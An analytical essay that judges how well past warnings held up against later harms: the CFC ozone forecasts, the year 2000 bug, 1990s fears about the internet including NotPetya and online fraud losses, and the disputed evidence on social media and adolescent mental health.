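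Arjan van Dijk and colleagues built a fuller model in 2013. They estimated that by 2030 the Montreal Protocol would be preventing about two million cases of skin cancer a year worldwide. Most skin cancers are treatable, so the number of deaths prevented would be far smaller.

Crop losses are less certain, since species and varieties of the same crop differ in how well they tolerate ultraviolet light. In 2021, Paul Young and colleagues calculated that without controls on CFCs, damage to plants in general would have reduced their absorption of carbon dioxide enough to make the planet 0.5 to 1°C warmer by the end of the century. That estimate relies on experiments with much smaller increases in ultraviolet light than their simulation produces. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, and their direct effect would add about 1.7°C.

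Rowland and Molina warned about ozone, so the avoided warming was mostly luck. Some of the climate benefits credited to the treaty also come from fixing a problem that the phase-out created. Manufacturers replaced CFCs partly with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not harm ozone but warm the climate. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which restricts these substitutes, will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. Counting that as harm prevented by the original warning would be a mistake, because without the warning, industry would have had much less reason to switch to hydrofluorocarbons.

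### Scoring the CFC forecasts twice

Between 1979 and the late 1990s, ozone fell by about 5% at southern mid-latitudes. At northern mid-latitudes it fell by 5.4% in winter and spring and 2.8% in summer and autumn, according to figures on the website of GDRC, a research centre. There was no clear change in the tropics, while more than 60% of the ozone over Antarctica disappeared each spring.

| Part of the forecast | Against the harm that occurred | Against the simulated world without controls |
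|---|---|---|
| Size | 16.5% looks too severe, and the lower estimates look about right outside Antarctica | Even 16.5% was too mild |
| Kind | Right | Right |
| Causal route | Right about chlorine, but missed the cloud reactions | The same, and the omission matters more |
| Date | Too late, since severe Antarctic loss had begun by the early 1980s | Too late |

The Academy's 1979 panel calculated how much ozone would be lost if people went on releasing CFCs. People largely stopped, so it is unfair to call the panel alarmist because the actual loss was smaller. One of the Academy's later, lower estimates came closest to that loss. But the low estimate of 1984 looks accurate mainly because governments did not rely on it, and it came from models that left out the most destructive reactions.

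The simulated loss, however, was larger than the 1979 panel had forecast. The panel expected about 8% of the ozone to be lost within thirty years, whereas Newman and colleagues simulated a loss of 17% by 2020, already more than the panel's figure for the eventual loss. Part of the gap arises because the simulation assumed growing production and the standard estimates did not, so scientific error does not explain all of it.

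The harm in the global forecast is best classed as "prevented", but the Antarctic hole was a missed harm. Nobody foresaw it, and it appeared while officials were lowering their estimates. The European Environment Agency could therefore include CFCs in its collection of missed harms, even though they are also the best-known case of a heeded warning.

### The year 2000 bug

To save memory, programmers in the 1960s and 1970s often stored years as two digits. A computer that read 00 as 1900 might calculate that a loan was a century overdue or fail to run. Repair was simple in principle but tedious, because dates appeared in obscure parts of many programs. Nobody could be sure how many of the roughly 50 billion microchips in medical devices, industrial controls and other equipment also depended on the date, according to an article published in The New York Review of Books before the rollover.

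Edward Yardeni, a Wall Street economist, warned the US Senate in 1997 of severe economic damage from the year 2000 bug, and in 1998 he put the chance of a global recession at 70%. Project Syndicate's *Y2K worries* mentioned possible failures of payment and transport systems. Some people expected "the end of the world as we know it" and stored food and water. In January 2000, John Koskinen, who coordinated the American government's response, said experts had convinced him that the world as we knew it would have ended if everyone had stopped work on the problem two years earlier.

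Governments and companies spent as much as $500 billion on repairs, according to *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005). The official estimate for Australia was A$12 billion, though Quiggin, an Australian economist who had been sceptical before the event, suspects this was too high. Australia's federal government spent A$544 million.

The year 2000 bug caused no cascade of failures, and the world economy grew strongly that year. On 1 January 2000, the worst failure reported from Australia or New Zealand was a bus ticket machine that printed the wrong date. A Slovenian magazine also carried the wrong date. One serious failure came to light months later in Sheffield, England, where a hospital computer had miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and given more than 150 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

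### Countries and firms that did little

If repairs had prevented a disaster, places that made few repairs should have suffered. Italy's official committee on the millennium bug did not meet until February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Italian organisations repaired only critical systems, and most advocates of a serious effort thought even this work was inadequate. Much of Eastern Europe and the developing world did almost nothing. In November 1999 a British industry body told travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. The American and Australian governments planned to withdraw most of their embassy staff from some of the unprepared countries.

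None of these countries had notable failures. Most small firms had none either, although surveys had shown that many of the 23 million in the United States were not ready. Unprepared schools opened in January with few or no problems.

Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so their accounting systems already had to handle the new date. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur in 1999, which implies nearly twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported a critical failure in 1999, Quiggin argues that the best estimate for 2000 was zero. The lack of failures could partly reflect luck. If failures were independent and three were expected in 1999, there would still have been none about 5% of the time, so up to five or six in 2000 would not have been surprising, which is still far from a collapse. But the calculation cannot rule out the feared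 cascade, in which many systems would fail together on one day, and earlier repairs may have prevented some failures in 1999.

He concludes that most of the money was wasted, and that organisations should have protected a few critical systems and used "fix on failure" for the rest, repairing programs only after they broke.

### Objections to the comparison

The American government's final report suggested that countries with small repair programmes depended less on computers. This may be true of the poorest countries, but Italy used computers widely. Quiggin also points out that the old mainframe programs most likely to contain the bug should have been most common in countries that were slow to modernise.

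A stronger objection is that these countries benefited from other people's work. When an American software company corrected a product, its customers in Milan received the corrected version too, so countries that spent little still got some of the repairs. Quiggin replies that Australia could then have waited for help as Italy did. That is a good argument against some of Australia's spending, but not every country could have waited, because somebody had to make the repairs. His comparison is much better evidence of what a country gained by spending more than Italy than of what the world gained from repairs as a whole.

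Shared software cannot explain why the microchips kept working, though. Officials had called for owners to check their equipment device by device, and nobody in America could check a lift or a factory valve in Italy. Huge numbers of those devices went unchecked and still worked, which is strong evidence that the most frightening part of the forecast was wrong.

Small firms are a weaker comparison. A shop with one personal computer and a bank with millions of lines of old code faced different risks, so the shop's good luck is little evidence of how the bank would have fared. Firms also tend not to report faults they fix quickly. In surveys before the new year, more than 70% of companies said they had already had date-related glitches, almost none of which the public knew about. The bug was therefore real and widespread, but Quiggin argues that the same figure supports his own position, because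 it shows that companies could fix most failures as they arose without anyone else noticing.

Some people defended the spending on grounds other than an averted disaster. Rankin (2000), in *Rankin On Thursday*, argued within a week of the new year that the benefits had exceeded the costs, and asked whether the work had been a necessary clean-up or something more. Many organisations replaced old equipment, listed their software for the first time and drew up emergency plans. Quiggin accepts that the work had such side benefits but thinks they were too small to justify the cost.

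Testimony from the people who did the work does not settle the argument either. Umpleby, a management scholar at George Washington University, reports that the manager of a large British project privately expected the effects to be small but hid this from his superiors because he needed their support to get changes made. People who recommended a cheaper approach risked blame, and in the United States lawsuits, if anything broke, while those who recommended repairing everything could always take credit if the new year passed quietly.

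The forecast of general collapse would have been too severe even if much less repair work had been done. Repairs to payroll, billing and banking software probably did prevent harm, but how much remains unresolved. An engineer could have estimated it by copying an unrepaired system, setting its clock forward and recording what broke and how long it took to fix. Many companies ran such tests to find faults, but the official reviews did not collect the results. Australia's final report was 17 pages and the American one about 30, and both mostly listed what officials had done. Looking back after 25 years, Quiggin's *Y2K* found that hardly anyone had changed their mind and that researchers had published almost no peer-reviewed work on how serious the problem had been.

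## Scoring a forecast when a different harm arrived: the internet

In the 1990s, some people expected the internet to collapse under its own traffic. Parents and senators feared that it would bring pornography to children, and security consultants warned of an "electronic Pearl Harbor", a surprise attack by computer that would cripple the United States. The internet did not collapse, and nobody has carried out such an attack in the form the consultants described. But victims now report losing more than $20 billion a year to online crime, mostly to fraud. Anyone scoring the old warnings has to decide how much credit a forecast of serious harm deserves when a different kind of harm occurred.

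### The collapse of 1996

In December 1995 Bob Metcalfe, the co-inventor of Ethernet, predicted in the trade weekly InfoWorld that the internet would "go spectacularly supernova and in 1996 catastrophically collapse". According to Elon University's database of early internet predictions, he gave eleven reasons. One was that the network already suffered overloads and flat-rate providers could not pay for the capacity it needed. He also expected major security breaches in early 1996 to drive serious users off the open network.

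Metcalfe repeated the forecast in a March 1996 column, which Khare (1996) passed on to a mailing list in *Metcalfe reiterates Inet collapse theory*. Metcalfe's new evidence came from an opinion poll rather than traffic measurements. An analyst at a market research firm of which Metcalfe was a director had polled colleagues around the world and concluded that the internet would go from "intoxication" to "hangover".

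Other networking specialists objected throughout the year. In *Was Bob a year too early?*, Bradner (1997) argued that the internet is a collection of separately run networks, and that while some would certainly have serious problems, it was hard to imagine all of them failing together.

In April 1997 Metcalfe ate the column with a spoon in front of about 1,000 people at a web conference. In a note to network operators, *Eating My Collapse Column* (1997), he described it as a prediction of "Internet collapses". The plural is easier to defend than his original forecast of a single collapse, because there had been large failures, including a 19-hour outage at America Online in August 1996. The original forecast was still wrong, and because Metcalfe had named a year, this was clear by January 1997.

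### Pornography and the Rimm study

In July 1995 Time magazine ran a cover story called "Cyberporn", with a picture of a shocked child at a keyboard. The story relied on a study by Marty Rimm, an undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University, published in the student-edited *Georgetown Law Journal*. Rimm said his team had surveyed 917,410 sexually explicit images, stories and film clips. Time reported that 83.5% of the pictures in certain Usenet newsgroups (public discussion boards) were pornographic. Senator Charles Grassley then told the Senate that the figure applied to all photographs on the internet.

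Donna Hoffman and Thomas Novak of Vanderbilt University published a detailed criticism within days. Most of Rimm's material came from private adult bulletin boards outside the internet, which customers paid to dial into. Time itself had reported that pornographic pictures made up about 3% of Usenet messages, and that Usenet made up 11.5% of internet traffic. Together, these figures put pornographic pictures at about 0.3% of internet traffic, a rough estimate because pictures are larger files than text. Time acknowledged the criticism three weeks after the cover. Congress restricted indecent material online in 1996 anyway, and the Supreme Court struck down the main restrictions a year later.

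The study was badly flawed and was discredited in 1995, but it was still reasonable to fear that children would often come across pornography online. In a 2022 survey by the charity Common Sense Media, 73% of American teenagers aged 13 to 17 said they had watched it online. Researchers disagree about how much this harms them.

### The "electronic Pearl Harbor"

Winn Schwartau, a security consultant, coined the phrase while testifying to Congress in 1991, according to the Journal of Information Warfare's *Winn Schwartau*. The biography calls his predictions "scarily spot on", but its author wrote it long afterwards and could pick those that had come true.

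The record of a 1998 U.S. Senate hearing, *S. Hrg. 105-614*, cites testimony from L0pht, a group of hackers, that a small, skilled team with enough resources could shut down communications and utilities and destabilise financial markets. Peter Neumann, a computer security expert, thought that attackers might bring down several national infrastructures at once. In 2012 Leon Panetta, then defense secretary, warned that attackers could also derail trains, contaminate water and kill people.

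Believers in the forecast could point to real incidents, but these were small. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *War in Cyberspace* describes a hacker in Sweden who jammed emergency telephone lines in Miami in 1997, and an attack in 1996 that almost cut off a New York internet provider's customers for a week. Officials also relied on a secret 1997 exercise called Eligible Receiver, in which about 35 people played the attackers. A Pentagon official said the team had proved it knew how to take down the country's power system, but the Pentagon would not release the proof.

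The most widely quoted evidence was that hackers had broken into Pentagon computers 250,000 times in 1995. George Smith disputed this figure in *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1998). The responsible agency had received about 500 reports. It believed that victims reported 0.2% of intrusions, so it multiplied by 500. If it had assumed a reporting rate of 2%, the estimate would have been 25,000. The scientist who had led the investigation of one well-known break-in called the figure bogus because it included harmless probes and mistakes by legitimate users. Smith also pointed out that some of the people raising the alarm would profit from it. An executive at a company that sold computer security was a main author of a 1997 report that urged the government to invest $580 million in computer security research.

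### NotPetya, the nearest match

On 27 June 2017 Russian military intelligence released malicious software, later called NotPetya, to disable Ukrainian banks, companies and government offices. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, explain how it spread. The hackers had planted a hidden entrance in M.E.Doc, an accounting program that most firms in Ukraine used to file their taxes. Once inside a company, NotPetya moved between computers with a tool that another group had stolen from the US National Security Agency and leaked two months earlier. Microsoft had already issued a fix, but NotPetya could collect passwords from a computer without the fix and use them to enter computers that had it. It scrambled the data on each computer and demanded a ransom. Victims who paid could not recover their data, because the attackers had not kept track of the codes needed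 to unscramble it.

NotPetya spread to multinational companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, and the drug maker Merck could not fill orders for some vaccines. Eight large listed companies reported costs totaling about $1.8 billion. Crosignani and colleagues estimate that those companies' customers lost at least another $7.3 billion. The White House called NotPetya "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history". It estimated the total damage at $10 billion, according to a Wired list carried by Zinio.

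NotPetya proved Smith half right. He had argued that viruses make poor weapons because they spread unpredictably and can hit bystanders and friends, as NotPetya did. But he had also thought that people would quite likely not notice if an enemy released a few extra viruses during a war, and they did notice NotPetya.

### A strict rule and a loose rule

Whether NotPetya was an electronic Pearl Harbor depends on the scoring rule. A strict rule requires an attack to match the description in every respect and hit the United States within ten years of the 1998 hearing, which is roughly what a worried listener would have assumed. Under a loose rule, any hostile computer attack that causes severe disruption counts, wherever and whenever it occurs.

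| Part of the worst case | As described in the 1990s | NotPetya | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Several national infrastructures fail at once | About $10 billion in damage, but no such failure in the United States | False | True |
| Kind | Loss of power, telephones and financial services | Companies, ports and offices lose their computers | False | True |
| Attacker | A hostile state, terrorists or a few skilled hackers | Russian military intelligence | True | True |
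| Route | Break-ins at the systems that run essential services | A corrupted tax program, then automatic spread | False | True |
| Date | None given, but presented as urgent | 19 years after the hearing | False | True |

The warning is false under the strict rule and true under the loose one, although both rules are applied to the same events of 2017. Even the one match under the strict rule is weak, because the warnings had named almost every possible attacker.

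Under the strict rule, the scientists who warned about CFCs would also fail, because they did not foresee the ozone hole over Antarctica. The loose rule is almost impossible to fail, because somebody was bound to attack important computers eventually. It is more informative to score the parts of a warning separately and then ask whether someone who acted on it would have been better off. A shipping company that read the 1998 testimony and began keeping offline copies of its systems would have recovered from NotPetya much faster, but a government that stockpiled generators for a national blackout would have gained little. The warning was useful about the kind of attack but much too severe about its size.

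Good defences may explain some of the difference in size. Ukraine is a partial test of this, because Russia had strong reasons to do as much damage there as it could. In December 2015 Russian hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers, but only for a few hours. Since the full-scale invasion of 2022, Russian missiles and drones have done far more damage to the power grid than hackers have. This suggests that a lasting national blackout is much harder to cause by computer than the 1998 testimony implied, although the attacks may have been limited partly by the extensive foreign help Ukraine has had with its computer security.

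As of December 2026, no publicly known cyberattack had shut down power, telephones and finance together across a country. Criminals have come closer to doing so than most governments. In 2021, *ransomware*, which locks a victim's computers until the owner pays, stopped work for several days at the meat company JBS and at Colonial Pipeline, which runs the largest American pipeline for refined fuel.

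### Who foresaw the harms that came

Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database* is a good place to look for people who expected other harms. It contains more than 4,200 statements by about 1,000 people, made between 1990 and 1995. Janna Anderson and 65 undergraduates collected them in 2003 from nearly 500 publications.

The database can show that somebody predicted a harm, but not reliably how many people did. Its compilers looked for people with something important to say, so they did not sample public opinion. They classified statements by topic, such as "Security/Encryption", so a researcher would have to read the entries to count the people who expected fraud. The compilers also found that the most common sign of a prediction was the word "will", so they probably caught more confident forecasts than cautious warnings that something might happen.

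Mass surveillance was a familiar fear. *Imagining the Internet* (2005), a book based on the database, lists the death of privacy among the predictions of the early 1990s, along with world peace and human extinction after a takeover by intelligent machines. One Elon University entry describes an earlier fear that computers would become a tool of Big Brother. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the US government was collecting records of most Americans' telephone calls and a great deal of internet traffic.

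The other three harms had already begun on a small scale. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, brought its first case over online fraud in 1994. Customs agents were pursuing people who traded images of child abuse through computer bulletin boards by 1993. In 1989 somebody mailed thousands of floppy disks containing a program that locked the recipient's files, and demanded $189, payable to a post office box in Panama. Two cryptographers, Adam Young and Moti Yung, described a far more effective version in a 1996 paper. But criminals had no easy way to collect ransoms anonymously until digital currencies such as bitcoin appeared more than a decade later.

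Specialists therefore knew about all four harms by 1996, so a lack of imagination cannot explain why societies prepared so badly for them. Their scale was much harder to foresee. The US tip line for child abuse material received about 3,000 reports in 1998 and more than 18 million in 2018, although a single image can generate many reports.

### Counting the losses

According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), people and businesses filed 1,008,597 complaints of internet crime in 2025 and reported losses of $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024. Reported losses were about $1 billion in 2015. From 2020 to 2025 they totalled roughly $71 billion, seven times the White House's figure for NotPetya.

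Fraud accounted for almost 85% of the 2025 losses. Fake investments cost victims $8.6 billion, and criminals who tricked companies into sending payments to the wrong account took another $3 billion. In most of these cases, the criminals deceived a person without needing to disable anything.

Ransomware most resembles the old fears, but the FBI's figure for it is far too low to be useful. Victims made 3,611 complaints and reported losses of $32 million, an average of about $9,000. That figure normally leaves out lost business, wages, equipment and the cost of outside experts. Some organisations report no loss amount, and others go straight to an FBI field office and so aren't counted. A single ransomware attack in 2024 on Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments, cost its owner about $3 billion.

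Money is also the wrong measure of harm for some crimes. In 2025 the FBI's centre received more than 75,000 complaints about sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish sexual images of the victim. Victims under 20 made 11,316 of those complaints and reported losing $1.3 million, which reflects very little of the harm.

The FTC's testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), put reported fraud losses in 2025 at $15.9 billion. The House Financial Services Committee (2026) calculates that this is 1,800% more than in 1997, though some of the rise may reflect easier reporting. The FTC's total can't be added to the FBI's because the FTC's database includes complaints from the FBI. At the same hearing, Bagdoyan (2026) testified in *Consumer Protection* that federal agencies had no common definition of a scam and no single estimate of the losses.

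Most fraud victims don't report it to any official body. One study that the FTC cites found that 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, while the Justice Department once estimated that 15% of fraud victims report to law enforcement. People reported $12.5 billion in losses to the FTC in 2024, so true losses would be about $260 billion at the first rate and $83 billion at the second. Both figures are probably too high, since people who lose more are more likely to complain. The FTC estimates that losses in 2024 could have been as high as $195.9 billion.

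The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) put online losses in 2024 at $119 billion or more. The federation's estimate for 2025, reported in beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), was $148.2 billion. Both totals are about seven times the losses reported to the FBI, which implies that victims report about 14% of what they lose. The estimate of 250,000 Pentagon break-ins came from the same kind of calculation, in which the result depends mainly on the assumed reporting rate. The fraud estimates are much more reliable because researchers have surveyed victims to find that rate and because the multiplier is 7 instead of 500.

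### Were the fears inflated?

Thierer (2013) argued in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* that public debate about the internet had repeatedly exaggerated its dangers. He used *technopanic* to mean an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new technology, especially to young people's use of it. He thought these panics depended on *threat inflation*, or stirring up more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify. As he described it, the case for regulating computer security was that one attack would eventually be catastrophic, so governments must regulate networks comprehensively before it happened. He saw no evidence that the internet was causing greater problems than earlier technologies had, and he preferred education and learning from experience.

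His argument fits the predicted collapse of 1996, the Rimm study and the 250,000 break-ins very well. In each case, people who stood to gain something, such as readers, votes or contracts, spread a claim that specialists could refute. He is less convincing about the internet's harms in general, because people can exaggerate the risk of one spectacular attack while underrating millions of thefts. He wrote four years before NotPetya, and the losses reported to the FBI have risen about twentyfold since 2015.

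The main reply to Thierer is that small losses, like those thefts, can add up to the damage once expected from a single attack. The warnings of the 1990s included no dollar figure to test this against, but a 2015 scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge did. It put the cost of an attack that blacked out the north-eastern United States at $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. By the Consumer Federation of America's estimates, online crime cost Americans about $267 billion in 2024 and 2025 together. But the losses reported to the FBI over six years total less than a third of the $243 billion estimate.

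The two kinds of loss are not really equivalent. A blackout destroys output and can kill people, whereas fraud mostly moves money from victims to criminals, some of whom would have used the telephone or the post if the internet had not existed. The sum therefore supports the claim that the internet has done very large damage, but it does not support the forecast of an electronic Pearl Harbor, because measures against a sudden attack on the power grid do not stop a stranger from talking a pensioner into a fake investment.

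Preparing for the wrong harm also uses resources that could go toward preventing other harms. Magid (2024), in *Fears of Generative AI Reminiscent of Past Moral Panics*, warns that panics draw attention to unlikely scenarios and away from likelier risks. In an example from a Center for Inquiry article (2006), Richard Clarke, a White House adviser who later co-wrote *Warnings*, persuaded President Clinton in the late 1990s to set up one centre to deal with both terrorists and hackers. According to the article, fear of an electronic Pearl Harbor led the centre to spend all the new money that Congress had earmarked against terrorism on FBI agents to investigate hackers. Nobody can show that spending the money on counterterrorism instead would have stopped the attacks of September 2001.

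## Measuring harm when its cause is disputed: social media

Researchers often agree that people have suffered but disagree about how much of the suffering social media caused, so the same early warning can look exaggerated or too mild, depending on which evidence a reader accepts. By contrast, people who lose money to a fake investment can name the fraud as the cause.

### Strangers, privacy and attention

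Facebook opened to Harvard students in February 2004, a few months after MySpace began. Over the next few years, parents mainly feared that adult strangers would use such sites to find children. The American television series *To Catch a Predator* filmed men arriving to meet people they had talked to online and believed were teenagers. In 2006 the House of Representatives voted 410 to 15 to make many schools and libraries restrict children's access to social networks, but the bill never became law.

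Campaigners often said that one in seven young internet users received a sexual solicitation each year. The figure came from a 2005 survey by researchers at the University of New Hampshire, who counted approaches by other teenagers as solicitations. About 4% of the young people surveyed described an aggressive solicitation, in which the other person made or attempted contact offline.

State attorneys general then asked the Internet Safety Technical Task Force, a panel of companies, charities and researchers, to examine the danger. *Enhancing Child Safety & Online Technologies* (2008), the panel's report, identified bullying and harassment, mostly by other young people, as the most frequent threats to minors. Police cases of sexual exploitation typically involved teenagers who knew they were meeting an adult man for sex. A child's family and psychological circumstances predicted risk better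 than which sites the child used.

These findings were good evidence against the popular picture of the danger, but weaker evidence about social networks themselves, because much of the research on police cases predated those networks. Facebook and MySpace also sat on the panel. The members did not all agree, and Enough Is Enough, a child-safety charity on the panel, wrote in its *EIE Statement Included in ISTTF* (2009) that parts of the online world "remain dangerous".

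In *A Privacy Paradox* (2006), the communication scholar Susan Barnes warned that teenagers were publishing intimate details without realising that marketers and government agencies could collect them. In February 2009 the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield told the House of Lords that social networking might leave the mind of the mid-21st century "almost infantilised", with a short attention span and little empathy. Greenfield's warning is the easiest of these worst cases to check because she gave a date and described the damage, although she gave no probability.

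### Hopes for democracy

Many politicians and journalists expected the same sites to spread democracy. During the Iranian protests of June 2009, the US State Department asked Twitter to postpone maintenance so that protesters could keep using it. Mark Pfeifle, a former US deputy national security adviser, proposed Twitter for the Nobel Peace Prize. In *The Net Delusion* (2011), the writer Evgeny Morozov objected that authoritarian governments would also use the networks for surveillance and propaganda. His objection was unusual at the time because most critics of social media were thinking about children.

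### Later accusations and earlier warnings

By the late 2010s, critics accused social media of worsening adolescents' mental health, helping to incite mass violence in Myanmar and enabling foreigners to manipulate elections. Someone had warned of each danger beforehand, but most of the warnings came after 2010.

In 1998 Robert Kraut and colleagues reported that people who used the internet more at home became slightly lonelier and more depressed, but when they followed up the same households, most of the effect had disappeared. The American Academy of Pediatrics warned doctors about "Facebook depression" in 2011, when Facebook was already seven years old.

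The warnings about Myanmar were much more specific. Reuters reported in 2018 that Aela Callan, an Australian journalist, had raised the spread of hate speech there with a senior Facebook executive in 2013. In 2015 David Madden, who ran a technology centre in Yangon, told staff at Facebook's headquarters that the platform could do in Myanmar what radio had done in the Rwandan genocide. He correctly identified the country, the kind of harm and the medium two years before the worst violence. According to Reuters, Facebook had only two Burmese speakers reviewing posts in early 2015. If Facebook did contribute to the violence, the harm was missed despite accurate warnings.

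The best-known warning about elections was that Facebook itself could swing a close one. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain pointed out in 2014 that the company could do this by reminding only one side's supporters to vote. In a 2010 experiment on 61 million American users, Facebook's reminders had raised turnout by about 340,000 votes. In 2016, Russian operatives posing as Americans, not the company, tried to influence an election through Facebook.

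### Correlations in large surveys

In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of 355,358 young people in Britain and the United States. Researchers can analyse such data in many defensible ways and may unintentionally pick one that suits them, so Orben and Przybylski ran tens of thousands of versions of the analysis. Technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, and its association with well-being was only slightly more negative than that of regularly eating potatoes.

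The share of variation is the square of the correlation, so 0.4% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. If the link were causal, a teenager whose use was one standard deviation above average and another whose use was one below would differ in well-being by about an eighth of a standard deviation. That difference is small for one teenager but might matter across a country.

Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and others replied that the analysis mixed social media with television, and girls with boys. When they looked only at girls and social media, they found correlations of roughly 0.15 to 0.2, which correspond to 2 to 4% of the variation. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, found a similar share, 1 to 5%, among 365 Australians.

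None of these surveys can determine whether social media use or unhappiness came first, since unhappy teenagers may turn to social media more. Studies that follow the same people over time can at least establish the order. *Social networking site use, depressive and anxiety symptoms in adolescents* followed 2,350 London pupils from age 11 or 12. Two or three years later, those who had begun with more than three hours a day on social networks had 47% higher odds of more severe depressive symptoms than those who had begun with half an hour or less. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* followed 1,195 Melbourne children and compared those who, as teenagers, used social media for more than two hours a day with those who used it for less than one. A year later, high depressive symptoms were more common among the heavier users by 6.3 in every 100 (plausible range 2.7 to 9.9).

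Both groups of researchers adjusted for other differences between the children, but only for those they had measured. If unmeasured trouble at home led a child first to spend more time online and then to become depressed, the result would look the same as if social media had caused the depression.

### Paying people to leave

Experimenters can remove that problem by choosing at random who leaves a platform. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues recruited 2,743 American Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections. From those willing to deactivate their accounts for four weeks for less than $102, they chose a group at random and paid them to do it. Those who left gained about an hour a day and reported well-being 0.09 standard deviations higher than the control group's. They also knew less about the news, and their opinions on political issues became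 less polarised.

Allcott, other academics and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran a larger version before the 2020 presidential election. They studied 35,442 users, paying some to leave one of the two platforms for six weeks and comparing them with users who left for one week. Emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations among those who left Facebook for six weeks and 0.04 among those who left Instagram for six weeks.

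Even a small average shift can move many people past a threshold. Suppose 20% of a population has high depressive symptoms, scores follow a bell curve, and everyone improves by 0.05 standard deviations. The share with high symptoms would fall to about 18.6%, or 14 fewer people in every thousand.

These experiments are strong evidence about adults who leave social media for a few weeks while their friends stay, but much weaker evidence about a 12-year-old who grows up with it or a school where everybody quits together. *Social Media and Mental Health*, by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022), comes closer to the school case. It compared American colleges that got Facebook at different dates between 2004 and 2006. After Facebook arrived, students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations relative to colleges still waiting for it. This effect includes any harm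 to students who did not join, but Facebook had no endless video feed then.

### Elections

In the 2020 experiment, leaving Facebook or Instagram had little or no effect on political polarisation, turnout or belief that the election was legitimate. People who left Facebook may have become slightly less likely to vote for Donald Trump, but the result missed the statistical threshold the researchers had set in advance. In a companion experiment, showing users the newest posts first for three months, instead of the platforms' usual selection, did not measurably change polarisation either.

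Critics of the feed experiment later objected that Meta had emergency measures against misinformation in place during it, so the normal feed contained less misinformation than usual. The experiments also can't show what would happen if everyone left the platforms, because politicians and newspapers would behave differently too. But they are evidence against the idea that a few weeks of exposure greatly changes the average voter's views.

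Evidence also suggests that the Russian campaign to influence the 2016 US election did limited harm. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) linked a survey of American Twitter users to the posts in their feeds. They found that 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian accounts, and most of these users already identified strongly as Republicans. They found no relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. The manipulation happened, but nobody has shown that it changed the election result.

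### Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began attacking the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and drove about 725,000 people into Bangladesh within a year. A fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council interviewed 875 victims and witnesses and studied satellite images, documents and videos. In 2018 it called an estimate of up to 10,000 deaths conservative. It described Facebook as "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet.

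An investigation like this can establish what people posted, who was behind it and what the army did, but not how many of the victims would have lived without Facebook. The mission acknowledged this by calling for an independent study of how far posts had led to real violence. Facebook's contribution may have been small, since the army had driven out some 200,000 Rohingya in 1978 and another 250,000 in the early 1990s without social media. But Facebook accepted in 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence.

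In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott estimated radio's contribution to the Rwandan genocide by comparing villages that could receive a station calling for the murder of Tutsis with villages where hills blocked the signal. He attributed about 10% of participation in the genocide to the broadcasts. Researchers could try a similar comparison using mobile coverage in Myanmar to measure social media's effect on violence there, but nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate.

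### Haidt and Odgers

In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that smartphones and social media had caused much of the rise in adolescent mental illness since about 2010. *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression*, a review of studies on Haidt's site After Babel, presents his position that heavy use precedes poor mental health. Proposed mechanisms include social comparison, perfectionism and the spread of emotions between friends. According to Human Journey's *The Anxious Generation*, he and Zachary Rausch went further in the 2026 *World Happiness Report*, claiming "overwhelming evidence of severe and widespread direct harms" large enough to change whole populations.

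Candice Odgers, a developmental psychologist who studies adolescents and technology, reviewed the book for *Nature* and said science did not support its main claim. She argued that when researchers find a link, it is often because already troubled teenagers use the platforms more or differently. She called the growing number of bans a mistake in an April 2026 talk, according to Platformer's *Why social media bans are gaining steam*. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in late 2023 that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level.

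Researchers disagree partly about which harms to count. In a University of Virginia account of the debate, Carr and Somers report that Haidt points to sextortion, citing more than 10,000 reports a month on Snapchat. The harm to victims is clear without correlational evidence, but sextortion can't explain a rise in depression among millions of teenagers who never received such a threat.

Odgers and Haidt also interpret the experiments differently. Odgers's side argues that the small effects of leaving a platform suggest it was not doing much harm. Haidt answers that a girl who quits alone may become isolated, so the experiments miss the benefit of a whole class quitting together. The study of Facebook's arrival at colleges gives him some support, but the effect it found was also small.

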